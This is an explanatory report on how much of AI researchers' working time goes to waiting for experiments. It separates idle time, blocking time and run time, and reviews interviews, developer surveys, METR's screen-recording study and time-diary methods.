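# How much of AI researchers' time goes on waiting for experiments

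## What counts as waiting on an experiment?

Machine learning research is mostly experimental because researchers can seldom work out on paper whether a change will make a model better. They have to make the change and see what happens. The computer can take anywhere from minutes to weeks to run the experiment. Meanwhile the researcher may be writing other code, sleeping, or watching a progress bar, and people call all of this "waiting".

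### How the work proceeds

The cycle starts with an idea, for instance that a model would get better at arithmetic if its training text included more worked examples. Someone writes code to test the idea and debugs it, since the code usually fails at first. The team then does a small test run. If the result looks good, they try the idea in a larger run and study the output, which may suggest the next idea or show that the last one was wrong.

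Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* and described much the same loop of hypothesis, experiment and results. All eight remarked on how much time engineering and debugging take. Thinking up hypotheses seemed quick by comparison, though Owen could not estimate the hours because it overlaps with reading other people's work and designing the experiment. Waiting is hard to time for the same reason, since it overlaps with nearly everything else researchers do.

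*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and tools, describes in unusual detail how the company trained SmolLM3, a language model with three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The team ran more than 100 ablations, which are test runs that change one thing and hold the rest constant, as well as a single main run that lasted 30 days. It felt safe dropping any change that did harm at small scale, but it tested changes that helped at small scale for longer before trusting them.

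Small tests can also make a useful technique look useless. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, one of whom said that some techniques work on large models but do nothing for small ones. For example, training on human ratings of a model's answers may not improve the early GPT-2 even though it works with GPT-3. Researchers therefore have to run some experiments on large models.

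### Runs, chips and queues

A run is one execution of an experiment on computers, such as training or testing a model. Training feeds the model text as tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and adjusts the model's parameters. Training time is roughly the amount of text divided by the speed at which the chips process it.

Hugging Face's standard test run trained a model of one billion parameters on 45 billion tokens. It used eight H100s, Nvidia graphics chips (GPUs) made for AI work, which each handled about 42,000 tokens a second. At that speed the run takes 37 hours, or a "day and a half" in the team's account. The main run trained a model three times the size on about 240 times as much text, and took 30 days on 384 chips. A run that only checks whether the code works may last a few minutes.

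The chips are expensive, so companies and universities buy them in bulk and share them among researchers. The computing capacity available for runs is usually called compute. A researcher submits a run to a scheduling program, which starts it once enough chips are free. The time between submission and start is the queueing delay. Small runs can fit into gaps, but a run that needs a few hundred chips close together may have to wait until many others have finished. One of Forethought's interviewees described a backlog of runs already waiting for compute, and therefore did not expect a large amount of extra thinking to speed things up enormously.

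A shortage of hardware is not always the only reason researchers wait for it. In *How to maximise our AI experiment throughput?*, a university researcher describes asking a research group what held its experiments back. Several members named hardware, which surprised the researcher because the group had good GPU servers, cloud access and a university cluster. One suspected reason was that students avoided the cluster. Submitting jobs to it is hard to understand at first, and students could no longer watch and debug a run as it went. Students who avoid the cluster may queue for one busy machine while others are free.

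The length of a run is also partly a choice. Using more chips shortens it, up to a point. *The longest training run*, by the research institute Epoch AI, argues that beyond some length a run does worse than one started later with better hardware and algorithms.

### Four quantities with one name

The idle share is the share of working hours in which a researcher does nothing useful because a run has not finished. This is probably what most people picture as waiting, and it is the easiest figure to reduce without changing the runs themselves. Machine Learning Mastery's *What To Do During Machine Learning Model Runs*, online by early 2015, recommends scheduling runs overnight, over lunch and at weekends, and using any unavoidable "blocking" run to think about the problem. One reader commented that they tended to drift off to Hacker News, a technology news site, and lose more time than intended.

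The share of time researchers spend idle depends heavily on how well they schedule experiments. *AI research and waiting*, a short note on a Durham University site, says that a properly scheduled experiment should waste little of the researcher's time, although some waiting happens during development anyway. The note also mentions delays unrelated to experiments, such as a package manager working out which pieces of software are compatible. A loosely worded survey question about waiting for the computer would count those delays too.

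Time spent watching and repairing runs counts as work rather than waiting. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), a list of over sixty tasks in AI research modelled on a US government database of occupations, includes "monitoring runs", which means watching them in progress, catching problems and getting them back on track. None of the list's six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) is waiting, as one would expect in a list of tasks. Repairs can be lengthy; the SmolLM3 team lost seven days to an unexpected training problem that forced a restart.

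Researchers are handing some of the monitoring of runs to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts the company's use of coding agents by Epoch AI's categories, lists monitoring runs among the uses that grew notably between January and August 2026. Delegating the monitoring frees researchers' time but doesn't shorten the run, unless the agent catches a failure that a person would have found the next morning.

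Blocking time is time when a project cannot move forward until a run finishes, including time the run spends in a queue. A researcher with two projects can have a lot of blocking time and no idle time. The usual remedy is to launch several experiments at once. SE-ML's *Enable Parallel Training Experiments*, a recommended practice for machine learning teams, advises planning for this from the start to avoid what it calls deadlocks. Forethought's interviewees said that coding takes up most of the time in small experiments, so a researcher who works mainly on those has much less blocking time.

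The last possible definition of waiting is wall-clock time with a run in progress, which counts nights as well as working hours. This figure is easy to get from computer logs, but it is weak evidence that anyone was held up. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* and listed "keeping GPUs warm" as a bad habit. A team with that habit could have runs in progress all day and night without waiting for any of them.

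*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, limits chip time and clock time separately. The AI system acting as the researcher gets 120 hours and a single chip, which it can use for at most 40 of those hours (40 GPU-hours). It also has a "wait tool" that pauses it until an experiment finishes. If the system uses all 120 hours, the chip will be idle for at least 80 of them.

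AI agents are the easiest case for seeing how the share of time spent waiting depends on what counts as waiting, because their logs are supposed to be complete. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave each agent eight GPUs and 16 or 24 hours to improve a small language model, then sorted the elapsed time by activity. Waiting for training runs, together with submitting and grading the results, took between 35% and 95% of that time.

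There are three things to know about that range:

- Whenever an agent trained a model while doing something else, the breakdown put the time under the something else, so the waiting category understates the time that training took.
- The 35% belongs to an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, and 36% of that agent's time has no recorded activity at all. Its true share could be anything from 35% to 71%.
- The instructions told every agent to keep its processes in the foreground, which discourages starting a run and turning to other work in the meantime.

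An agent like this works through the night on a single project, so its idle share, blocking time and time with a run in progress are nearly the same. These measures can differ widely for a person, so it would be a mistake to apply the agents' percentages to people.

### Critical path and serial fraction

Some steps of a project don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest time in which the project can be finished. If there had been exactly 100 SmolLM3 ablations, all of the standard size, running them one at a time would have taken about five months, and the team had roughly three months for the entire project. But the team had 192 chips for ablations, enough to run 24 at once, so all 100 would have taken about eight days.

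Runs launched together cannot build on each other's results. Hugging Face recommends adopting each change that works as the new baseline and testing the next change against it, which means doing the runs one after another. The length of the critical path (the longest chain of steps that must happen in order) depends on how much a team insists on learning from one run before it designs the next, and I know of no log that records this.

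The serial fraction is the share of a project's length that remains however fast people or AI systems think and however many of them there are. Forecasters want to know it because many of them expect AI systems to take over AI research. Under a rule called Amdahl's law, the part that cannot go faster limits how many times faster the whole project or field can advance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic already improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR reportedly sees no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

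A shortage of chips is a separate limit from waiting, though discussions of waiting often conflate the two. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes research as a combination of labour, which supplies ideas and code, and compute, which tests them, with each only as useful as the other allows. On this view, a laboratory can be short of compute even if every run finishes within an hour, because it has more ideas than it can test. More chips would fix that shortage, but they do much less for a chain of runs in which each has to wait for the result of the one before.

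### An invented ten-day project

In a made-up example, a project lasts ten eight-hour working days, or 80 working hours out of 240 hours in total. During working hours, runs hold up the project's next step for a total of 24 hours. The researcher works on another project for 18 of those hours and is idle for the other 6. Four more runs take 16 hours each overnight, and the project can't continue without their results. The morning after each one, the researcher spends an hour reading the logs and fixing whatever broke.

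| Quantity | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Idle share | 6 of 80 working hours | 7.5% |
| Watching and repairing runs | 4 of 80 working hours | 5% |
| Blocking time in working hours | 24 of 80 working hours | 30% |
| Wall-clock time with a run in progress | 88 of 240 wall-clock hours | 37% |

This researcher could truthfully give any of the four answers when asked how much of the job is waiting. The percentages also have different denominators, since the 30% is a share of hours worked and the 37% is a share of all hours. Blocking time measured over all hours would also be 88 hours, but only because every run in this project blocks and no two overlap. An extra run that nobody needed to wait for would increase the wall-clock figure but not blocking time.

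For forecasting, it is more useful to split the full 240 hours. Runs take 88 of them, hands-on work takes 56, and the remaining 96 are six nights when nothing runs. An AI system that thinks faster than a person and never sleeps can reduce the 56 hours and the 96, but it can shorten the 88 only by using fewer or shorter runs, or perhaps by doing some runs at the same time. If two of the overnight runs did not need each other's results, they could have shared a night, given enough chips, and the critical path would have been 16 hours shorter.

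## What have AI researchers said about their time in interviews?

Since 2024, interviewers have asked AI researchers about their work, mostly to learn how much of it AI could take over. Neither of the two most relevant studies includes a direct question about how long researchers wait for experiments. What the researchers said about their time is still useful, as long as it is read with the original questions in mind.

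### Eight interviews in 2024

One of the earliest detailed accounts comes from the eight interviews, mentioned earlier, that David Owen did for Epoch AI with funding from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes the method in full. Owen invited researchers and engineers who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience, and found them through recent papers, professional contacts and referrals.

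Three of the eight interviewees worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial AI labs. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Four had helped develop large language models, three by working on training and one by testing models after training. Two mostly managed other people. The group is fairly varied for its size, but it isn't a representative sample of the profession.

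Each interview lasted an hour. Owen planned to spend 10 to 20 minutes on the person's work, starting by asking them to describe a typical day. Most of the remaining time went on predictions about automation and on two example tasks, which Owen took from tests of AI agents that were then under development. If Owen kept to the plan, the eight people spent at most two hours and forty minutes in total describing their working days.

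Owen then looked for themes that came up more than once and tagged each participant's answers with them, a method social scientists call coding. The results show how many people emphasised a theme, as in "six participants emphasised planning", but not how many hours they spent on it.

Owen started from an existing description of machine learning experiments and extended it with what the participants said. The result has six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. All six are things a person does, so a complaint about a slow run would presumably have gone under running experiments, along with the work of launching and checking runs.

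### Three numbers that look like shares of time

Six of the eight participants stressed the importance of planning, and one said that a poor choice of topic harms the whole project. Planning seemed to take little time compared with engineering and debugging, though Owen inferred this from how people described their work, since nobody had timed it. The more senior participants spent less time on engineering because they had moved towards managing others.

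Three participants came close to giving a number. Their remarks relate to the two test tasks, for which Owen's script includes a question about how much time a person would save if AI could do such work.

| What the participant said | Share of what | Where waiting could hide |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of their time "would be automated" | One person's working time | In running the experiments, if the AI agent does that as well |
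| Debugging is "probably like 70%" | One person's coding time only | In rerunning the code to see whether a fix worked |
| "hours or days in a multi-month project" | The length of a project | Unclear, since the participant may have counted only hands-on work |

The 60% and the "hours or days" both refer to carrying out a well-defined experiment and reporting the result. In Owen's example, the agent would replace a language model's attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, with a "sparse" version that skips many of the comparisons. The agent would then train the model a little further and measure how well it did.

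The participant who said 60% had spent at least a month on different versions of sparse attention, so the example was very close to their job. The participant who said "hours or days" thought this coding was not that complex. Two days is about 3% of the working days in a three-month project, so the two answers could differ by a factor of 20.

Some of that gap probably comes from the difference between time spent on a task and time saved by automating it. The more sceptical participant thought researchers need to write new code themselves, because the decisions they make while coding help them understand what went wrong later. A researcher who holds this view would save little time by automating the coding, even if it took weeks. Five participants were broadly optimistic about automating this task and three were broadly sceptical.

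The participant said that debugging takes 70% of coding time "if everything after the time it doesn't work counts as debugging". Owen gives no figure for how much of the week this person spent coding. If it were half, debugging would take 35% of the week.

The same participant expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a complex training method called UL2. A round of debugging normally includes running the code again. A one-minute rerun hardly counts as waiting, but some faults only show up after hours of training or on many chips at once. Part of the 70% may therefore be time spent waiting, but the interview doesn't show how much.

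### Why so few people mentioned runs

Only two of the eight researchers described running experiments as substantial work, and both worked on large-scale experiments. One kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments with a timetable for each, and had to consult the scheduling program's documentation to submit them. The other prepared batches of experiments, launched them, and then tried to make sure none failed because of a fault in the computing cluster. People who worked on small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task.

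The interviews don't show that waiting is a minor matter for most researchers. Owen asked people to describe their day and their key tasks, and people answer such questions by listing tasks, not time spent waiting. A researcher who starts a 14-hour run at six in the evening has nothing to say about those hours, and someone who turns to a second project while the first is stuck will describe the second project. In both cases the wait is long but doesn't appear in the answer.

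What people mention also depends on what the interviewer has just asked. Another participant, whom Owen does not quote on running experiments, later gave "babysitting training runs" as an example of very labour-intensive work when the conversation turned to which tasks would make good tests for AI agents.

The two large-scale accounts mostly describe working on runs rather than waiting for them. But the spreadsheet timetable was probably used to manage a queue, since teams tend to draw up timetables for chips when there are not enough to start everything at once. The same participant also called colleagues' questions about ongoing projects "blockers". A project can be stuck because a person has not replied, and an interviewer who asked only about experiments would miss that.

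Owen called the qualitative nature of the work a key limitation and described the participants' estimates as approximate and speculative. To address this, Owen suggested measuring how researchers use their time "through screen recording or similar means". One interviewee had similarly suggested tracking researchers' time and looking for the problems that take up most of it.

Screen recording would probably measure the idle share well, because an hour in which a researcher looks at a progress bar and then at the news is easy to recognise. It would be much worse at measuring blocking time, because a recording of someone working on project B does not show whether project A could have moved forward meanwhile. Measuring that would also require matching the recordings with the logs of the computing jobs and asking the researcher which result each next step depended on.

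### Twenty-five interviews in 2025

A year later, in August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed a larger group of 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports the results. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, faster each time.

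They had invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. Seven of the 25 had written about AI systems that do research or improve themselves, eight came from conference workshops on related subjects, and ten came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The group is bigger and more senior than Owen's, but it leans heavily towards people who already think about automating research.

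The script's 14 main questions covered how the participants expected AI to speed up AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and what the risks and remedies might be. None were about how the participants spend their own time. The first author alone developed the codes from the transcripts, so there is no check on whether a second reader would have tagged the passages the same way.

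Compute came up often. In 11 of the 25 interviews a participant named it as something that could limit progress towards automated AI research, against five interviews for data. At first sight this looks like evidence that researchers wait for runs, but "limited by compute" can mean several things:

- Each run takes too long, which holds up whatever comes after it.
- There are too few chips to test all the ideas people have, even though each test is short.
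- The AI agents that do the research need chips themselves.
- The next, larger model needs more chips than anyone has.

Only a complaint about long runs is directly about waiting, although a shortage of chips also creates queues. Field and colleagues did not separate these meanings. Some of their participants saw the limit on compute as an engineering problem that more scaling would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth. The researchers also counted ten transcripts that mention limited compute as a reason for companies to keep their best models for their own research instead of selling access to them. A single figure quoted from this study for "compute is the bottleneck" could therefore come from either count.

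One research scientist at a leading company said that people's time is currently "a very key constraint on progress", and that it will stop being one once AI systems can judge their own answers well enough. If that is right, many results are ready before anyone has time to deal with them, and shorter runs would help less than one might think. This is one person's opinion, given in an answer about the future, but it conflicts with the usual view that researchers are held up by their machines.

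Most of the participants also distinguished in some form between having research ideas and carrying them out (15 transcripts). Two thought the hard part of having ideas is telling the good ones from the bad. This skill affects waiting indirectly, because a researcher who is better at rejecting bad ideas in advance needs fewer runs to make the same progress.

Field and colleagues quote only one remark about slow feedback, and it concerns other sciences. A PhD student said that proving a new drug works can take months or years of laboratory work, so they expected AI to reach its milestones later in those sciences. The student evidently thought feedback in AI research was faster. A two-week training run is short compared with a drug trial, but it can still take up about half of a month-long project.

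By contrast, most of the researchers Forethought interviewed said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. But they were asked about a hypothetical world with far more AI labour, which may explain much of the contrast.

### Accounts of a working day

Some researchers have described their days without an interviewer choosing the topics. These descriptions are anecdotes, and people tend to write about days that went well, but the accounts show what happens while an experiment is running, which the interview studies mostly leave out.

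On the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024), Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that launching experiments is easy but brings "inherent slowdowns", so researchers often want several streams of work going in parallel. He said that feedback may not come fast enough to stay on one thing, and that it is hard to work out what went wrong. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How do top AI labs vet architecture/algorithm changes*, quotes the passage.

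Douglas clearly describes blocking time that a researcher makes useful by switching projects. But Douglas also mentions the complications of working with other people, and the post's author took the passage to be largely about friction in big teams. The post's author also thought that most of Douglas's own work at the time was not directly relevant to the question.

Prakhar Agarwal, an applied researcher at Meta's Superintelligence Labs according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI, Now At Meta*, described a shortage of chips in Business Insider's *I work at Meta's Superintelligence Labs and used to be at OpenAI*. Agarwal said a lab cannot simply hire more people, because everyone needs compute and a larger team has to divide it further. Agarwal also said a task that looks like a day's work can take a week, but attributed this to unknowns and did not mention queues.

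Agarwal adds that researchers look for weaknesses in the current version of a model and try to fix them before a deadline. If they miss it, the next version may not have the same weaknesses. A result that arrives a few days late could therefore be worth much less, and measures of waiting time would not capture that loss.

An engineer who keeps computing systems working at OpenAI said in the company's *Discovering the minutiae of backend systems* that meetings dominate Tuesdays and that debugging and coding take up the rest of the week. Some of the debugging starts when a colleague reports that a job is running slower than it did the day before. The engineer doesn't mention waiting.

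In more recent accounts, researchers use coding agents and spend much less time on hands-on work. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, machine learning researcher Colin Raffel describes how an AI model wrote the scripts for some experiments, debugged them and launched the jobs. Raffel estimates that this would have taken a person a day or two. The model did it in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar. The experiments were still running while Raffel wrote the essay, so the fifteen minutes don't include the full time they took to run.

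Shorter preparation increases the share of a project's time spent waiting for runs, even if each run takes as long as before. If preparation takes 12 hours and the runs take 6, the runs make up a third of the total. If preparation drops to fifteen minutes, the same runs make up 96%. Owen's participants described their work in 2024, when writing and debugging code filled much of the day, so their answers may be a poor guide to how researchers divide their time now.

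Dimitris Papailiopoulos, another machine learning researcher, made a similar observation in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in February. He used to test a new idea by putting something together clumsily or by asking a student to run something short. Now a first answer takes almost no human effort, only a coding agent and "a few days of GPU time".

GPU time counts chips as well as hours, so the few days of GPU time in this remark were not necessarily a few days of waiting. Three days of GPU time takes three days on one chip, but could take about nine hours on eight chips if the work divides evenly.

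The LessWrong post *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* gives the fullest description of a day with agents. Its author mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a good day, the author has an idea, gives it to an agent with the necessary background, and does something else while the agent runs the experiment on a rented chip. The author comes back "a short while later" to read and edit the report, and runs several of these loops in parallel.

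The author says that much of what they run takes a while, and that they can use this downtime by rotating between agent sessions as each one finishes. But they find repeated switching "frazzling" and don't think they need to keep every agent busy, particularly when no next experiment seems exciting. They say reviewing the agents' work takes up the most time.

That matches what the research scientist told Field and colleagues, that people's time is the constraint. In this way of working, the agents wait for the researcher at least some of the time. If an interviewer asked how much of the day goes on waiting, the author might say "hardly any", even though a run may be in progress from morning to night.

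### What the answers can support

Even a careful estimate of the share of working time spent waiting would depend on the length of the working week, which varies a lot. Interconnects' *Burning out*, an essay about the pace of AI work, cites a Wall Street Journal article on AI workers who put in 100-hour weeks. Someone working those hours is at work for about 60% of a week-long run, compared with about 24% for someone who works 40 hours.

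The interviews are much better for identifying categories of work than for estimating how long each takes. A study that timed researchers would need separate categories for checking on runs, arranging who gets which chips, rerunning experiments during debugging, reading results and waiting on colleagues, because researchers have described each of these as part of the job. Without these categories, an observer could easily count a morning spent repairing a crashed run as waiting, or a three-hour rerun as debugging.

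Interviewees also give reasons why waiting might take up more time in one place than another, such as the size of the experiments or how many projects a person can keep in mind. Counting how many people gave a reason doesn't show how much time it accounts for. If 11 of 25 people mention compute, the share of time they lose to it could be 5% or 50%.

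## What do surveys of working hours find, and how far can they be trusted?

Surveys could supply the hours that the interviews leave out, because a questionnaire can ask hundreds of people for a number. For more than twenty years, pollsters have asked data scientists and programmers how they spend their time, but hardly any of the many percentages they have collected describe waiting.

### Data scientists and programmers

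For *Study on the Importance of and Time Spent on Different Modeling Steps*, Munson surveyed 57 people in 2010 and early 2011 who had used machine learning in fields such as medicine, advertising and robot control. Each picked one project and estimated the percentage of time spent on each of six steps, from collecting the data to studying the finished model. The median estimate was 14% for building the model, which included choosing an algorithm and tuning its settings, and 20% each for collecting the data and cleaning it.

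The 14% covers only hands-on work, not time spent waiting for models to train. Munson told people to count their own and their colleagues' effort but to "omit computer time", so a model that took a week to train would add only the few minutes that somebody spent starting it.

Nine of the 57 sets of answers did not add up to 100%, so Munson rescaled them. Eight were only slightly off. In the ninth, the six steps came to 27%, because the respondent had spent the rest of the time on things the list left out, such as planning the project and publishing the results. Rescaling multiplied all of this person's figures by 3.7, so a step that took 10% of the project would have counted as 37% in the results. One odd answer hardly affects a median, but rescaling can seriously distort the results when many people's answers need it.

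Ten years later the software company Anaconda surveyed nearly 2,400 people in more than 100 countries, not all of them data scientists. *Data Prep Still Dominates Data Scientists’ Time, Survey Finds*, a news report on the results, puts "model training and scoring" (scoring means using a trained model to make predictions) at 11% to 12% of the day. Loading and cleaning data took about 45% and visualisation about 21%, while choosing models and putting them into use each took 11% to 12%.

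Those figures add up to between 99% and 102%, which leaves no room for meetings, email or waiting. The 11% to 12% is therefore a share of the time people spent on the listed tasks. The news report doesn't explain whether someone who trained a model over lunch should have counted the lunch, so respondents may have counted such time differently.

Neither survey is about researchers at AI companies. Most respondents were applying fairly standard methods to a business or scientific problem, and their models probably trained in minutes or hours. Testing changes to a large language model takes far more runs, and much longer ones.

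Surveys of software developers are bigger, and one is unusually open about its method. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) invited 6,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers in India and the United States to complete a questionnaire in June and July 2024. They got 484 complete responses, about 8%. They had first interviewed 12 developers to draw up the list of 16 activities the questionnaire covered.

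The list includes coding, meetings, mentoring and setting up a development environment. It has no entry for waiting, although programmers often wait for a program to build, for tests to finish or for a colleague to review their code. The task lists from the interviews also leave out waiting.

Respondents reported the hours they had spent on each activity over the last five working days, and Kumar and colleagues divided each figure by that person's total. Meetings and other communication came to about 12%, coding to 11% and debugging to 9%. Because each person's shares then add up to 100%, the results hide any double counting, such as a developer listing 55 hours of activities in a 40-hour week.

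An earlier Microsoft survey found a noticeably different share of time spent coding. *Today was a Good Day*, by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, analysed 5,971 responses from the company's developers. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) cites this work for developers spending 17% of their time coding, 14% fixing bugs and 15% in meetings. Tom Zimmermann, who worked on both Microsoft surveys, said on a 2019 Microsoft Research podcast that developers write code for 96 minutes on a good day and 66 minutes on a bad one, which is 20% and 14% of an eight-hour day.

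The drop from 17% to 11% may be partly real, since the 2024 survey took place while Microsoft was pushing its developers to work on security. But the 2024 list also has separate entries for writing tests and tidying up existing code, both of which a developer could reasonably call coding. Adding entries to a list reduces the share of time each one gets. An entry for "waiting for something to finish" would probably have lowered the shares of several other activities, perhaps debugging most of all.

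### Answers that add up to 300%

Between February and April 2026, the evaluation group METR surveyed a more relevant sample of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 87 software engineers. The survey was mainly about how much more valuable AI tools made their work, but METR also asked them how they divided their working time between activities.

METR found participants through the code-sharing site GitHub, university and conference directories, its own staff and their contacts, and the social network X. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, and it paid roughly 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. With so few replies, any estimate of waiting time could easily be too high or too low. Someone with a long run in progress and nothing else to do is probably more likely to fill in a long questionnaire than someone having a busy week.

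METR did not analyse the answers about working time in its report because it lacked the capacity. A breakdown for the 71 researchers may be possible, but nobody has published one. METR did check for bad answers, and the most common warning sign by far was an impossible allocation of time.

METR added up the lowest percentages consistent with each person's answers. It gave the person a penalty point if the sum reached 150% and another if it reached 300%, which means the person claimed at least three hours of activity for every hour at work. It also gave points for other oddities, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI tools in general, and dropped anyone with more than five points.

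METR removed only 10 of its 359 respondents. An impossible time allocation alone counted for at most two points, so most people who gave one presumably stayed in the sample. Such a lenient filter makes sense for a survey about the value of AI tools, but using the time data would require a stricter one.

Some of these totals must come from carelessness or misreading the question. But a careful, honest person can also report a total over 100%, because activities overlap. In a made-up example, a researcher works a ten-hour day and spends four hours coding, two hours reading and writing, two hours in meetings and two hours idle while a run finishes. Runs hold up one of their projects for seven of the ten hours, including the two idle ones. The table shows four ways a survey could record this day.

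| How the day is counted | Waiting | Coding | Reading and writing | Meetings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the researcher was doing | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Every hour in which a run held up a project | 70% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 150% |
| The same answers, rescaled to 100% | 47% | 27% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| No category for waiting | none | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

The 20% is the idle share and the 70% is blocking time. The 47% measures neither, because it depends on how much the researcher did while the runs were going. If they had filled the two idle hours with more coding, it would have dropped to 41%, even though the runs took just as long.

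Waiting is easier to double count than other activities because it takes no attention. Nobody can write much code while chairing a meeting, so those two activities overlap little, but waiting can overlap with everything else, including more waiting. A researcher with three projects, each held up by its own run, could report spending 100% of their time waiting on each one.

Many questionnaires avoid impossible totals by accepting only answers that add up to 100%. This makes the data look better, but respondents still have to decide how to count the hours when they did other work while an experiment ran. Most would probably count those hours as the other work, so their reported waiting time would be close to the share of time they were idle. A few would not, and the researcher analysing the survey couldn't tell which respondents had used which method.

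### What the screen recordings showed

In 2025 METR ran an experiment that didn't have to rely on memory alone. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

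The programmers recorded their screens while they worked. Becker and colleagues had people watch 143 hours of the recordings and label what was happening roughly every ten seconds, using categories such as coding, testing, reading, writing instructions for an AI system, waiting for its output and reviewing that output. They discarded recordings if there were technical faults, if the programmer had broken the rules about AI, or if the length differed by more than 20% from the time the programmer had reported. This left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

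When the programmers could use AI, they spent about 4% of their time waiting for its output, or about five minutes in a two-hour task. They were also idle, meaning that nothing was happening on the screen, for a somewhat larger share of their time than when they worked without AI. The programmers disagreed about whether the waiting mattered.

The 4% is one of the few directly observed waiting shares for people who write software, but it is a poor stand-in for waiting on experiments:

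- The programmers were waiting for a chatbot or coding assistant, which in early 2025 usually answered in seconds or minutes, while a training run can take days.
- Becker and colleagues asked for tasks of at most two hours, so any work with a long wait in it was unlikely to be included.
- The main labels had no separate entry for waiting on a test or a build. That time presumably went under testing or, if the screen was still, under idling.
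- A still screen doesn't prove that a person is idle. They may be thinking, sketching on paper or talking to a colleague.

The experiment is better known for showing that programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, so their later estimate was off by about 40 percentage points.

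The programmers went wrong when they had to compare a task they had done with an imaginary version of the same task done without AI. This gap doesn't prove that nobody can report their own time, though people often cite it as proof. The 19% comes from times the programmers reported after each task, with screen recordings as a check. The programmers also predicted fairly well which tasks would be long, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times.

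Estimates of waiting may be off by less than 40 points, because they don't require a comparison with an imagined situation. But they require people to add up many separate intervals from memory, and people probably remember the evening when a run crashed much better than thirty waits of four minutes. When Joel Becker presented the experiment at an AI Engineer conference in 2025, an audience member argued that people's memory of how long a task took is especially unreliable, even when their sense of how productive they were matches other measurements.

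Estimates of time saved can also change a lot from one year to the next. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who say AI saves them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year, even though AI tools improved. Developers had probably become used to the tools and were comparing their work with a new idea of normal, though the mix of respondents may also have changed.

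METR repeated its experiment from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, but this time did not trust the result. METR (2026) explained in February that the main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of them kept some tasks out of the study for that reason. METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026.

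A smaller problem in the same study matters more for measuring waiting. Some programmers found it hard to report how long a task had taken, because they gave it to a coding agent and worked on something unrelated until the agent had finished. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for people who run several agents at once. AI researchers have had the same difficulty with training runs for years. The 4% figure from early 2025 is probably out of date, since agents now work alone for much longer.

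### Remembered weeks and written diaries

Social scientists have compared people's estimates of their working hours with recorded hours for decades. The records are usually time diaries, in which people write down what they did during one whole day. The sociologist John Robinson and several colleagues found that people's estimates of their working week were too high on average when compared with such diaries, and that the gap was largest for people who claimed the longest weeks.

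Part of that pattern may come from the way the comparison works. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs pointed out that if people make random mistakes, those who claim 75 hours will include many who work 60 and guessed too high, while people who work 75 and guessed too low will be in a lower group. The top group would therefore seem to exaggerate even if the errors cancelled out across all workers.

Either way, a given claim of a very long week is probably too high, which makes the idle share look smaller than it is. Nine idle hours are 11% of an 80-hour week but 15% of a 60-hour one. This error is much smaller than the gap between 20% and 70% in the example above, so it matters more to define waiting carefully than to measure the week exactly.

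It isn't clear how well findings about the whole working week apply to small parts of it, such as waiting for an experiment. Fixed points, such as when they arrived and left, help people remember a week, but a wait has few of these. The computer's log records when a run started, but the researcher may not have noticed when they ran out of other things to do and started waiting.

### Diaries, prompts and recordings

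A diary fixes part of the problem because it covers a single recent day and the hours have to fit into it. Many time-use diaries also have a second column for anything else happening at the same time. A researcher could write "reading a paper" in the first column and "run in progress, project stuck" in the second. The first column would give the idle share and the second would give blocking time, without any need to rescale totals.

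The second column only works if people fill it in, and someone absorbed in project B may forget that project A has been stuck since ten o'clock. Diaries are also a burden, and METR's participants complained of fatigue after just one questionnaire.

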